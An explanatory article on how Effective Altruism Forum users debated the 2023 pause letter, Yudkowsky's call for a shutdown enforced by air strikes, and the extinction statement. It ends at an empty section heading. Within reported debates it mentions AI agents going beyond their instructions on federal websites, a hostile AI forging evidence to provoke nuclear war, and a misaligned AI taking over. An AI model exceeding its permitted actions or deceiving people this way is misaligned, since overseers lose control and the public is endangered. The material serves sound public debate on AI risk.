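# How the EA Forum reacted to the 2023 AI pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME article and the extinction statement

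## What did the three statements say, and what was the EA Forum?

In spring 2023, three public warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) appeared within nine weeks. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, released an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The same day, TIME magazine ran an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that six months was far too little and called for a worldwide shutdown. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by leading scientists and the heads of several major AI companies.

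Each text set off a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the main online discussion site for effective altruism. This movement tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruists had long regarded AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The three warnings brought that worry to a mass audience. Forum users disagreed about whether the demands were feasible, whether the tone would persuade people or repel them, and how the sudden attention would affect their cause.

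### The three texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. (Training is the computation that produces a model.) OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that covered every key actor, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for lasting measures, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not call for a halt to AI research in general.

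The pause letter cited propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation, so a person could sign it without giving much thought to extinction.

Two days later the Future of Life Institute gave more detail in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff had written the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and the other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. There was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", so the staff suggested using the total computation used in a training run as a proxy, with the pause applying above some threshold. They conceded that the governance measures on their list would take longer than six months, and the pause was meant to channel political will towards those measures.

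Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was first on the list of signatories, followed by Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Further down were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI trained large models. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also signed. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose work a pause would have interrupted most, are not on FLI's list of prominent signatories. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on the first day. By 5 May there were 27,565, and FLI has since raised the count to 31,810.

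The Future of Life Institute's own page dates the letter 22 March, but DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) reported that it was published on Wednesday 29 March, the same day it reached the Forum. According to the institute, someone had shared the embargoed text early on social media, and pranksters added false names before the staff had a working check on signatures.

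Yudkowsky wrote his article alone, and it had no signatories. He wrote that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to current systems, and that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill literally everyone. Engineers normally learn from failure, but he thought a failed first attempt with a superhuman system would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

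Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of specialised chips (GPUs) that companies use to train their models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wanted governments to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers in the alliance to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. These few sentences about force came to dominate the Forum's discussion of the article.

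The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, was 22 words long. Its signatories wanted the world to make it "a global priority" to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, along with other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. In a short preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern.

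The extinction statement did not call for a pause, a law or a treaty. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for guardrails, new institutions and global cooperation, but signing the statement did not mean endorsing his remarks. That helps to explain who was willing to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all did. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both Turing Award winners and the two most cited computer scientists. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both the statement and the pause letter. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories on the first day, far fewer than FLI had gathered, though the Center had verified each one by email or personal contact.

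### The Forum before the letter

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the Forum. Its staff surveyed users in August 2023 and received 609 valid responses (Cheng, 2024, *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*). Cheng reports about 4,500 monthly and 13,700 yearly active users for the twelve months to early September 2023, counting only people who had logged in. The Forum was small by social media standards. A few very active users wrote a large share of its content, and from March 2023 AI safety was the most frequent topic.

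When the letter came out, the community was also still dealing with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors and its best-known supporter. The EA Forum (2023) listing for 29 March includes a 133-point post linking to one prominent member's reflections on the collapse. Two days earlier, Peter Wildeford had posted a defence of the movement's core ideas, "EA is three radical ideas I want to protect", which reached 653 points, about three times the score of the pause letter.

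Some of that nervousness probably carried over into the AI debate. In the letter's thread, the user Tristan Williams mentioned a recent desire to keep away from "potentially fraught figures" and asked whether that was a reason not to endorse a letter Musk had signed. He did not name FTX, but most readers in March 2023 would have recognized the allusion.

The idea of slowing AI down had appeared on the Forum before 2023. In December 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued for taking it seriously in a long essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI". She saw a double standard among people who feared extinction from AI. They were willing to try to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, but dismissed stopping the dangerous machines as hopelessly ambitious because it meant coordinating a lot of people. Grace didn't claim to know that slowing down was right,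 but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved a lot of thought before anyone rejected it.

Much of the essay replies to the belief that technology cannot be stopped. Grace pointed to valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, and to others that stalled for no strong reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing around 300,000 Americans a year at the time. If economic forces were that weak for penicillin, she saw no reason to assume they would be irresistible for AI.

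She then challenged the arms race argument that if one side holds back, a less careful side will win. Her model has two players who can each build or abstain. A player who builds uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes the other's ten. In this version, building is always the better choice. If the other player builds, you lose one unit by building and ten by abstaining, and if the other player abstains, you gain nine by building and nothing by abstaining.

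Now suppose that any building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything both players own. A lone builder gains nine units if the world survives and loses eleven if it does not, an average loss of one, so it is better to abstain as long as the other side abstains. If the other side builds, a player who joins in loses six units on average, while one who abstains still loses ten. The best policy is therefore to copy the other player. If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, neither side should build, whatever the other does. Grace said openly that the numbers were invented. She argued that whether a race exists depends on how likely catastrophe is, and that people who cited the race as a reason to hurry had seldom done this calculation.

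Forum users admired the essay, but not all of them were persuaded. One recommended featuring it on the site but disagreed with its main argument, and quoted two objections from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. The first was that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a slowdown, so a misaligned AI built later might find it easier to take over. The second was that restrictions would tend to fall on the wrong companies. If the public demanded limits on firms that say they are building human-level AI, the limits would apply to those with safety teams but not to competitors who dismiss the risk and say they are just making powerful tools. Another user doubted that the public would be easy to convince, because friends and family had reacted only with disbelief, but acknowledged that poor explanations might be to blame and did not want to give up. Someone else wanted to see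 polls before deciding.

People on the Forum had argued about whether to slow AI down, but hardly anyone had prepared a campaign for it. When the letter appeared, a user called jackva asked why the field did not have a better-considered text ready, given that specialists must have seen such an opening coming. MaxRa, who admitted being fairly new to AI governance, guessed at two reasons. First, public advocacy had not been a priority, partly because nobody was sure what to advocate and partly because people preferred to talk directly to policymakers and leading researchers. Second, the field was tiny, and some of its key topics depended on one or two extremely busy people. This guess fits with Grace's complaint three months earlier.

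### Threads, votes and what the scores can show

All three texts appeared on the Forum as linkposts, posts that link to something published elsewhere and open a discussion of it. Zach Stein-Perlman posted the letter as *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) at 04:04 UTC on 29 March, and the TIME article followed at 23:30 the same day.

Readers can vote a post or comment up or down, and the weighted sum of the votes is its karma. They can also cast a separate agreement vote on a comment to show whether they think it is right. Only the karma vote affects the commenter's standing and the comment's visibility. The separate vote is meant to let readers reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

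In the listing for 29 March, the letter's thread has 220 points and 38 comments, and the TIME thread has 212 points and 75 comments. The thread on the extinction statement, two months later, drew 28 comments. Both March threads have fewer points than another post listed that day, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment", which has 329 points and 66 comments. Aschenbrenner counted roughly 300 researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 100,000 working on machine-learning capabilities. He wanted a research effort on the scale of the first moon landing.

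The scores don't show that the Forum preferred more research to a halt. Posts had no agreement vote, so an upvote on the letter's thread might mean "I support the pause", "people should see this" or "thanks for posting". Voters may well also reward an original essay, like Aschenbrenner's, differently from a post sharing someone else's text, like Stein-Perlman's.

A post's points also don't show how many people voted for it. According to the EA Forum's *Vote strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a new user and two from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth between one point from a new user and 16 from a user with 500,000 karma. At 10,000 karma it is worth nine, so 25 users at that level could have given the letter more than its 220 points. In a later debate about whether this is fair, *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user complained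 that a couple of heavy downvotes can sink a reasonable comment, and another replied that weighted votes help keep moderation manageable.

Comment counts have a similar weakness. Eleven people wrote the 21 comments at the top of the letter's thread, on a site with thousands of active users. Part of the argument also took place elsewhere, especially on LessWrong, a sister forum with more AI specialists, where Williams found the comments on the letter "brutal".

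Finally, the surviving totals include votes cast long after the event. Early in the TIME thread, Wil Perkins objected to showing Yudkowsky's article to people outside the movement. Another user, Vasco Grilo, was puzzled to see that the comment had fallen to −8, as he had upvoted it despite disagreeing with it. Anyone who checked then would have thought that Forum users wanted the comment hidden, but its score is now +7.

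## Did Forum users think the six-month pause letter was worth backing?

Most commenters thought the letter was worth backing, although few defended its wording. In Stein-Perlman's thread, the five highest-scoring comments came from users who had signed the letter or favoured it, and no commenter's own criticism of the text scored more than 10. Supporters mostly cared about what the letter might lead to, while critics read it as a policy proposal and found it lacking in substance.

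### Timing and wording

Chris Leong accepted that critics of the letter's timing had a point, but it was already out and nobody could take it back. He wrote that organisers would struggle to persuade people to sign a second letter, and that winning attention for it would be harder still. He wanted to back this letter instead of waiting for a perfectly timed one, because he thought it was opening up the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public and politicians treat as respectable.

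MaxRa was wary of staking much reputation on a text that might not be well thought through, and expected political will to grow over the coming years as AI's economic and cultural effects became more obvious. In MaxRa's view, people worried about AI could also leave the letter unsigned and bring better suggestions to the debate it had started. Greg Colbourn, who had been up until the early hours drafting his own call for a global moratorium, thought that even a much better letter would do less good in two months, once the shock of GPT-4 had faded.

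In hindsight, Leong's fear that there would be only one chance seems exaggerated. Two months later, Bengio and Russell signed the extinction statement, this time alongside the heads of three leading labs. The letter may have made the statement easier to sign, which would fit Leong's argument, but there is no way to test this.

The user aqwalnut asked why the pause should start now and last six months. The letter named GPT-4 and listed various dangers, but did not explain which of them a larger model was likely to create. "This kind of rhetoric rather disturbs me," aqwalnut wrote. Colbourn replied that the organisers could have explained more but probably wanted broad appeal, and so mentioned lesser worries such as jobs.

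Peter McCluskey guessed that six months was about the longest pause the leading companies might comply with, and that the letter's timing depended on when the organisers had secured a few big names. He didn't think they had secured enough, and he hoped for a better version soon.

Nobody in the thread gave a technical reason for choosing six months. Another user, Will Aldred, quoted an unflattering explanation from Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing professor then working on AI safety at OpenAI, who concluded that six months might not save civilisation but was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences. Aaronson had heard a colleague, a longtime sceptic about AI doom, say he signed the letter because GPT-4 had made academics' papers on ChatGPT's safety problems obsolete within months.

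### Signatures, Musk and China

The false names on the list of signatories embarrassed even sympathetic readers. JWS considered the unverified signatures one of the letter's main faults. Larks wondered whether the broken embargo had caught the organisers unprepared, which matches the Future of Life Institute's own account. JWS still supported the letter on balance, reasoning that the US government was one of the few actors that could coordinate the competing labs and gain time. JWS also did not think any good would come of both the public and the government staying silent.

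Aldred questioned Elon Musk's motives for signing the letter. He quoted a Forbes article which said that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had tried to take the company over in 2018, failed, and left without making a large donation he had planned. The article suggested that Musk was now using FLI, which his foundation largely funded, against OpenAI because it had overtaken him. Aldred, who had signed the letter himself, thought this was perhaps 20% of the reason the letter existed. On 16 April he added that Musk had incorporated a company called X.AI on 9 March, almost three weeks before the letter came out, and had secured thousands of Nvidia processors for it.

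That is a good reason not to take Musk's signature at face value, but it has little bearing on the others. Aldred also quoted Bengio, who said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier but had changed his mind because of an unexpected acceleration. Tristan Williams worried that the public would dismiss everyone on the list as developers who had fallen behind and were trying to retake control. Colbourn thought a broad enough list would give everyone somebody to admire. Williams doubted it, because people now seemed quicker to avoid a cause over one supporter they disliked.

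Geoffrey Miller wrote the thread's highest-scoring comment, at 51 points, which attacked the argument that America must keep going or China will win. He wrote that the United States has 4% of the world's people and that its AI industry was imposing an existential risk on the other 96% without their consent. Americans had used the same reasoning to build the atomic bomb before Germany and the hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union. He argued that in both cases they had exaggerated how close the rival was, and that "we were the bad actor".

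His second example is weaker than his first, since the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in 1953, less than a year after the first American one. JWS gave a simpler reply to the race argument, saying that if China's leaders want a Chinese century, an uncontrollable AI would take it from them too.

Miller had also claimed that American companies have a legal duty to put quarterly profits first. He backed down when MaxRa questioned this. A user called Jason agreed that there is no such duty, but said shareholders would soon replace most boards that seriously cut into earnings. If that is right, a voluntary pause would have been difficult whatever the companies' leaders believed.

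### Was LessWrong harsher?

Williams posted the same long comment on both sites, and he was right about the tone on LessWrong. One user there called the letter underhanded or, at best, confused. Another equated a pause with surrender to death, because another country would use the time to build automated weapons. Several were appalled that the list of signatories had briefly included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. But the letter had defenders there too. One answered the main objections point by point, and a critic who had first raised five complaints later decided the letter did an acceptable job of showing how many different people wanted slower progress.

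LessWrong users were also much more suspicious of government than Forum users. One liked the idea of a six-month pause but still refused to sign the letter after sleeping on it. He would rather argue with technology executives who could change their minds than give vague powers to officials who, he thought, did not understand the problem. JWS noticed this suspicion and wondered whether it reflected a difference between American and British attitudes.

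LessWrong users also discussed how a pause would affect competition. Some thought OpenAI's lead was fairly safe, because a company that is clearly ahead has room to slow down later, and they objected that the pause would shorten that lead by six months. Users also worried that companies barred from larger training runs would work on better algorithms instead, which might bring dangerous systems closer. On the Forum, Williams mentioned the objection about OpenAI's lead in passing, but nobody in the letter's thread developed it.

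### Piper's doubts about the proposal

The competition argument first appeared in full on the Forum on 6 April, when staff reposted an essay by the journalist Kelsey Piper. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Piper (2023) wrote that she would slow AI down now and slow it further later. Researchers finally had models capable enough to study for signs of deception, and she expected five years of work on them to achieve a lot. She was much less sure that the proposed six-month pause would help.

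Piper wrote that the proposed pause might affect only OpenAI, since hardly anyone else could train a model larger than GPT-4 within six months. Rivals could use the time to catch up, and OpenAI might then respond with an even bigger training run than it had planned. She also feared that the labs would simply resume after six months and leave the public thinking the pause had been for show. She preferred continuing commitments, with outside auditors testing each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities. She thought the most important time to pause would be when the next model might be able to replace humans entirely, and that this pause should last as long as necessary.

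In the replies, a user called Lizka summarised a Twitter thread by Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, about "hardware overhang". If governments ban large training runs while chips keep improving, companies can make a sudden jump in scale when the ban ends. Barnett thought small steps were safer, because researchers could test their safety methods on slightly stronger models each time. A ban could also end abruptly, for example if a war broke out and a government wanted powerful AI quickly. Finnhambly found this convincing and was surprised that so many effective altruists supported the proposal, when their literature on AI governance warned so often about races.

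Some supporters had never expected a pause. In the letter's thread, RedStateBlueState wrote that the point was to raise awareness and that "we should take the win". Miller similarly told Piper that getting AI safety into respectable conversation was probably worth far more than a six-month pause. If publicity was the aim, almost every objection to the letter's details loses force, but the letter also becomes somewhat less candid. A company that took the request seriously could reasonably ask why people had signed it if they thought the pause was beside the point. Finnhambly saw the value of the publicity but did not accept "practice" as a sufficient reason to pursue a bad policy.

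### Could GPT-5 build GPT-6?

The urgency of a pause depended partly on how soon AI might speed up its own development. Colbourn replied to aqwalnut that OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to speed up work on GPT-5. He argued that if GPT-5 could then make GPT-6 on its own, the process might accelerate out of control and produce a superintelligence with goals incompatible with human life. He asked how confident anyone could be that this would not happen.

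Titotal, another user, put the chance of GPT-5 making GPT-6 alone at "approximately 0%", because OpenAI trained these models to predict text. OpenAI had said only that GPT-4 helped with support, sales, content moderation and programming. In titotal's experience, it replaced the tedious part of coding that people did by searching the web, and still made plenty of errors. Colbourn answered that saving engineers' time still made the project go faster, and that GPT-4 was not far from being able to copy itself when told to. Titotal replied that even a printer could "replicate" GPT-4, and that copying was easy compared with designing something new and better. Titotal was less certain about GPT-6 or GPT-7, which might be able to build a successor if the job amounted to adding computing power and automating the training process, but expected disappointing results.

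OpenAI has since released both GPT-5 and GPT-6. People were still doing much of the work, and OpenAI itself said that humans were "still central". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that in October 2026 the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models.

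So titotal won the bet as Colbourn had framed it. An agent that succeeds at 46% of short tasks is far from able to build a successor alone. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row, with independent odds and nobody to correct the failures, the agent would finish it about once in 2,400 attempts.

Titotal's reasons have held up less well. Systems that began as text predictors now do a substantial part of AI research, and Colbourn was right in his more modest claim that they would speed up the work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was using agents to produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work. In November the testing organisation METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which found that AI systems' research abilities were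 also getting harder to measure.

### From a six-month pause to agreed limits

No pause followed the letter. The Forum's organisers returned to the idea in September 2023, when they invited eleven people to debate it over about a week. By then the argument was no longer about six months of restraint by the labs. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with another participant, David Manheim, that the world needed to halt large training runs and that countries and international corporations should arrange this through a multilateral agreement.

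One of the opening essays on the other side argued that governments would never agree on a worldwide pause, and that a partial one would push research into countries with looser rules and force safety researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. The essay also repeated the hardware overhang objection, assuming that computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate it grows about 15% in six months and sixteenfold in ten years. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long halt but a fairly weak one to the pause in the letter, unless companies spent the six months stockpiling chips.

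A month later, in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Stephen Clare (2023) discussed how to win support, using opponents of new housing in Britain as an example. Their most effective organisation calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and it helped shape a planning system that grants permission sparingly. Clare suggested that AI campaigners could likewise demand safety audits, ethics reviews, compensation for displaced workers and proof from companies that their models were safe. If nobody could meet those demands, development would stop for a while without anyone having called for a pause. Clare first wrote that such rules would "ostensibly" aim at safety, but after feedback he revised the post the next day, removing that word and stressing that he wanted safe progress.

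Several readers doubted the comparison. One wrote that successful campaigns against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had opposed the technology by name. Another thought that radical demands made moderate ones respectable, as when Extinction Rebellion's call for net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025 helped bring a 2050 target into the mainstream. Leicht has since put Clare's view more bluntly. In *Press Play To Continue*, he called a pause "bad policy and worse politics" after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. A bill is far from a law, but this one suggests that politicians no longer see the idea as untouchable.

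Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI also stopped training its latest models twice in three months in 2026. The first halt, in July, followed the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The second, in September, came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Both halts were OpenAI's responses to its own incidents and did not bind anyone else.

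The same month, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that AI development needed to slow down. President Donald Trump disagreed, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. This reasoning, which Miller had attacked in 2023, was still shaping American policy.

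In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They suggest using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

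This is closer to Piper's repeated checks than to a single six-month stop, and it tries to define "more powerful", which the letter had left open. Altman and Brockman also argue that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and say that the September halt had "a real competitive cost". Critics of the letter had made a similar point about OpenAI's lead.

The letter quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced labs might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and responded, "That point is now." Constantin noted that more than three and a half years later, OpenAI's leaders had still not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

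## How did the Forum argue over Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown enforced by air strikes?

Unlike OpenAI's leaders in 2026, Yudkowsky said how far governments should go against anyone who broke the rules, up to an air strike. The threat would apply only after powerful states had agreed to stop large training runs and someone had defied them, so he was not asking anyone to bomb a data centre that existed in March 2023. By the next morning, Forum users were arguing about what he had proposed.

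### Treaty enforcement or attacks on outsiders?

The user jacquesthibs (2023) shared long extracts from the article in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, and most of the argument took place in the comments. David Mathers was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, apparently even against nuclear powers. He thought effective altruists now had to take seriously their own warnings against naive utilitarianism, by which he meant doing "crazy-sounding stuff" because a quick calculation favours it. Naive utilitarianism was a sensitive subject because FTX had collapsed less than five months earlier.

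Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, agreed with the warning but liked the proposal. He saw it as an international treaty "with teeth", and said that supporting such a treaty did not make other extreme ideas acceptable. Mathers answered that "with teeth" obscured the violence involved. Yudkowsky wanted to attack any country that built a forbidden cluster, whether or not it had signed the treaty, and Mathers did not count that as enforcement.

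Daniel Eth saw less of a difference. He thought the signatories of the Biological Weapons Convention might well respond, possibly with military force, if a country stayed out of the treaty and flagrantly disregarded it. He expected diplomacy to come first and economic sanctions next, and thought smaller countries might give in if the major powers were united. Bensinger added that nothing in the plan was unusual for someone who believed advanced AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He thought Yudkowsky was just being frank about what that belief implied.

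JWS offered two precedents, Israel's air strikes on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and on a suspected nuclear facility in Syria in 2007. As far as JWS knew, neither had led to war. Jason pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. Greg Colbourn imagined the "rogue" data centre as the work of terrorists or some other private group, and hoped the host government would rein it in. Jason doubted that anyone could build such a system unless the host country let them. Jason added that bombing the group would still mean attacking that country's territory, unless the group worked from a ship in international waters.

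Yudkowsky settled part of this dispute in two notes, dated 30 and 31 March, which follow the full TIME text on the Forum. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, not nuclear ones, even if its owner threatened to respond with nuclear weapons. The "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that the owner would carry out this threat. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance, because he blamed both world wars on countries' failure to make clear what would lead them to use force.

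The notes support Mathers on who might be attacked. Yudkowsky accepted that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and he called an alliance that threatens outsiders "extraordinary", though he cited the 1981 strike as a precedent. So Bensinger overstated his case when he said there was nothing unusual about the plan. Eth, for his part, had written that the military response could plausibly include nuclear weapons. Bensinger correctly objected that Yudkowsky had never said so, and Eth retracted that part of his comment on 1 April.

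Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He called it a horrible last resort and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

### Would the threat work?

On the evening of 30 March, titotal (2023) posted *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, which gave four arguments against threatening nuclear-armed countries. The post has only 19 points, but several people from the TIME thread wrote long replies.

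Titotal first asked readers to imagine that China gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatened to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley if it refused. Titotal put the chance that the United States would comply at under 1%, because the Americans would suspect a bluff and giving in would invite more ultimatums from China and others. They would be more likely to hide their data centres and speed up AI research, hoping that AI could defend them against nuclear weapons. China would then have to back down or start a war that might turn nuclear, and neither would make AI any safer. A treaty with many members would run into the same problem as soon as a nuclear power refused to join.

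RobertM thought blackmail was the wrong comparison. Blackmailers who get what they want can come back for more, but the allies would only want to ensure that no data centre anywhere could carry out a training run above a certain size. RobertM conceded that governments probably would not understand this today, but thought they might in a world that had managed to pass such a treaty.

Titotal then compared two treaties that are identical except that one allows strikes on nuclear-armed states. The outcomes differ only if a nuclear power starts building a forbidden cluster and all other attempts to stop it fail, in which case the first treaty leads to nuclear blackmail and the second does not. This comparison leaves out the chance that a believable threat would stop the country from starting. Still, defenders of the clause need that deterrent effect to be large, and they gave little evidence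 that it would be. Titotal accepted that the threat might work if an AI trained on a cluster like GPT-4's had already killed millions of people, because both sides would then see such clusters as weapons.

Titotal's second argument was that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options. Governments could spend billions or even trillions on alignment research, impose sanctions, or try to cut a defiant country off from the internet and chip supplies. Larks replied that the world takes murder seriously too, and still relies on armed police to enforce the law. Mathers objected that this reasoning would justify state violence against any threat. The comparison also fails in a critical respect, because a murder suspect usually cannot destroy the city that sends the police.

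RobertM gave a better answer, arguing that peaceful pressure works partly because both sides know what will happen if it fails. But, as a user called dsj pointed out, most treaties work without an armed threat. Countries often keep to them because they fear sanctions or expect the other side to stop complying if they do. UriKatz added that a treaty could rule out starting a nuclear war over AI and still be enforced in plenty of other ways.

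The third argument was moral. If a small country like Uganda built an AI to find a cure for a disease plaguing its people, foreign powers would order it to stop and bomb it if it refused, even though it had never signed their treaty. RobertM thought the case too unlikely to matter much, and compared the country to someone who forces others to play Russian roulette to gain an unrelated benefit. Eth also thought force could be justified against a state that had not signed, but he acknowledged that governments had used false claims about weapons of mass destruction as a pretext for immoral military action.

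Titotal's last worry was that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. It might fake evidence that Russia was hiding a cluster, to provoke the allies into an attack that would start a nuclear war. RobertM replied that humanity would already be doomed in that scenario, and Eth doubted that an AI able to outwit everyone would need a nuclear war. Both replies assume an overwhelmingly capable AI. A weaker one could also forge evidence, and so could a government looking for the kind of pretext Eth had described.

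### Who would have the right to strike?

Devin Kalish leaned towards supporting the proposal but wished critics would focus on its legitimacy. People within a country usually agree on how a bill becomes law, so they can tell police from gangsters, but there is no such agreement between countries. Kalish asked how many states would have to sign the treaty, what share of the world's population they would need to represent, and what body could give them authority. Kalish also asked whether NATO, if it signed, could threaten China without acting like "the mafia writing threatening letters to AI developers", and whether the enlarged group could threaten Russia if China then joined.

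Yudkowsky had relied heavily on the difference between lawful and unlawful force, so Kalish thought he should have defined it. Otherwise readers could assume whatever definition they liked, and Yudkowsky would avoid the most relevant criticism. Kalish admitted that Yudkowsky was not the only one with this problem, because almost everyone who accepts state force but rejects private violence is unsure how to apply the distinction to force between countries.

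Kalish was less worried about the nuclear risk itself. NATO members promise to defend one another, even though the invasion of one member would be less terrible than a global nuclear war. They accept the risk because a believable promise makes an invasion less likely. But Kalish conceded that no existing arrangement really combined this kind of nuclear commitment with control over what other countries may build, and that the combination might amount to something new.

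### Did the plan require near-certainty of doom?

Some users thought the plan made sense only for people whose p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, was close to 100%. A user called justsaying wrote that greatly increasing the risk of nuclear war was worth it if p(doom) was above 99%, but "absolutely insane" if it was below 20%. Justsaying's own estimate was below 20%, as were those of most AI experts, according to justsaying. Titotal agreed that the proposal was plausible at Yudkowsky's near-certainty and a bad idea at lower estimates. RobertM thought a response on roughly this scale could be right at 10–20%, and told titotal to do the calculation before ruling it out.

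Bensinger argued that even a 15% risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war. Justsaying then asked him how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, and how much the strategy would reduce the risk from AI. Nobody in the thread answered either question with figures.

An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose enforcing the ban adds 20 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, and a nuclear war would be a quarter as bad as extinction. The extra danger is then equivalent to 5 points of extinction risk (20 × ¼), so enforcement is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 5 points. Halving a p(doom) of 15% would cut it by 7.5 points, which is enough, while removing a fiftieth of a p(doom) of 99% would cut it by only about 2 points.

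With these numbers, a threat that halves the risk is worth making at any p(doom) above 10%, but one that removes only a fiftieth of the risk is not worth making even if doom is certain. So the plan does not generally require a p(doom) near 100%, though that is a common claim, and a very high p(doom) is not enough to justify it. Titotal's example of the Chinese ultimatum amounts to an argument that the threat would remove almost none of the risk. If that is right, even Yudkowsky's own estimate of p(doom) would not justify the plan.

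The result also depends on how bad nuclear war is compared with extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might consider it three quarters as bad. Enforcement would then have to cut the risk by more than 15 percentage points, and halving a 15% risk would cut it by only 7.5. The relevant p(doom) is also the risk remaining after most countries had signed the treaty, which titotal reasonably expected to be lower than the risk in 2023.

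Mathers also thought that people who know their estimate is far higher than most experts' should be cautious about taking extreme action, even if they have already adjusted it for the disagreement. Otherwise they might do things that most experts consider harmful. But he acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only advising governments, which would also hear from experts with more typical views.

### Would the tone drive people away?

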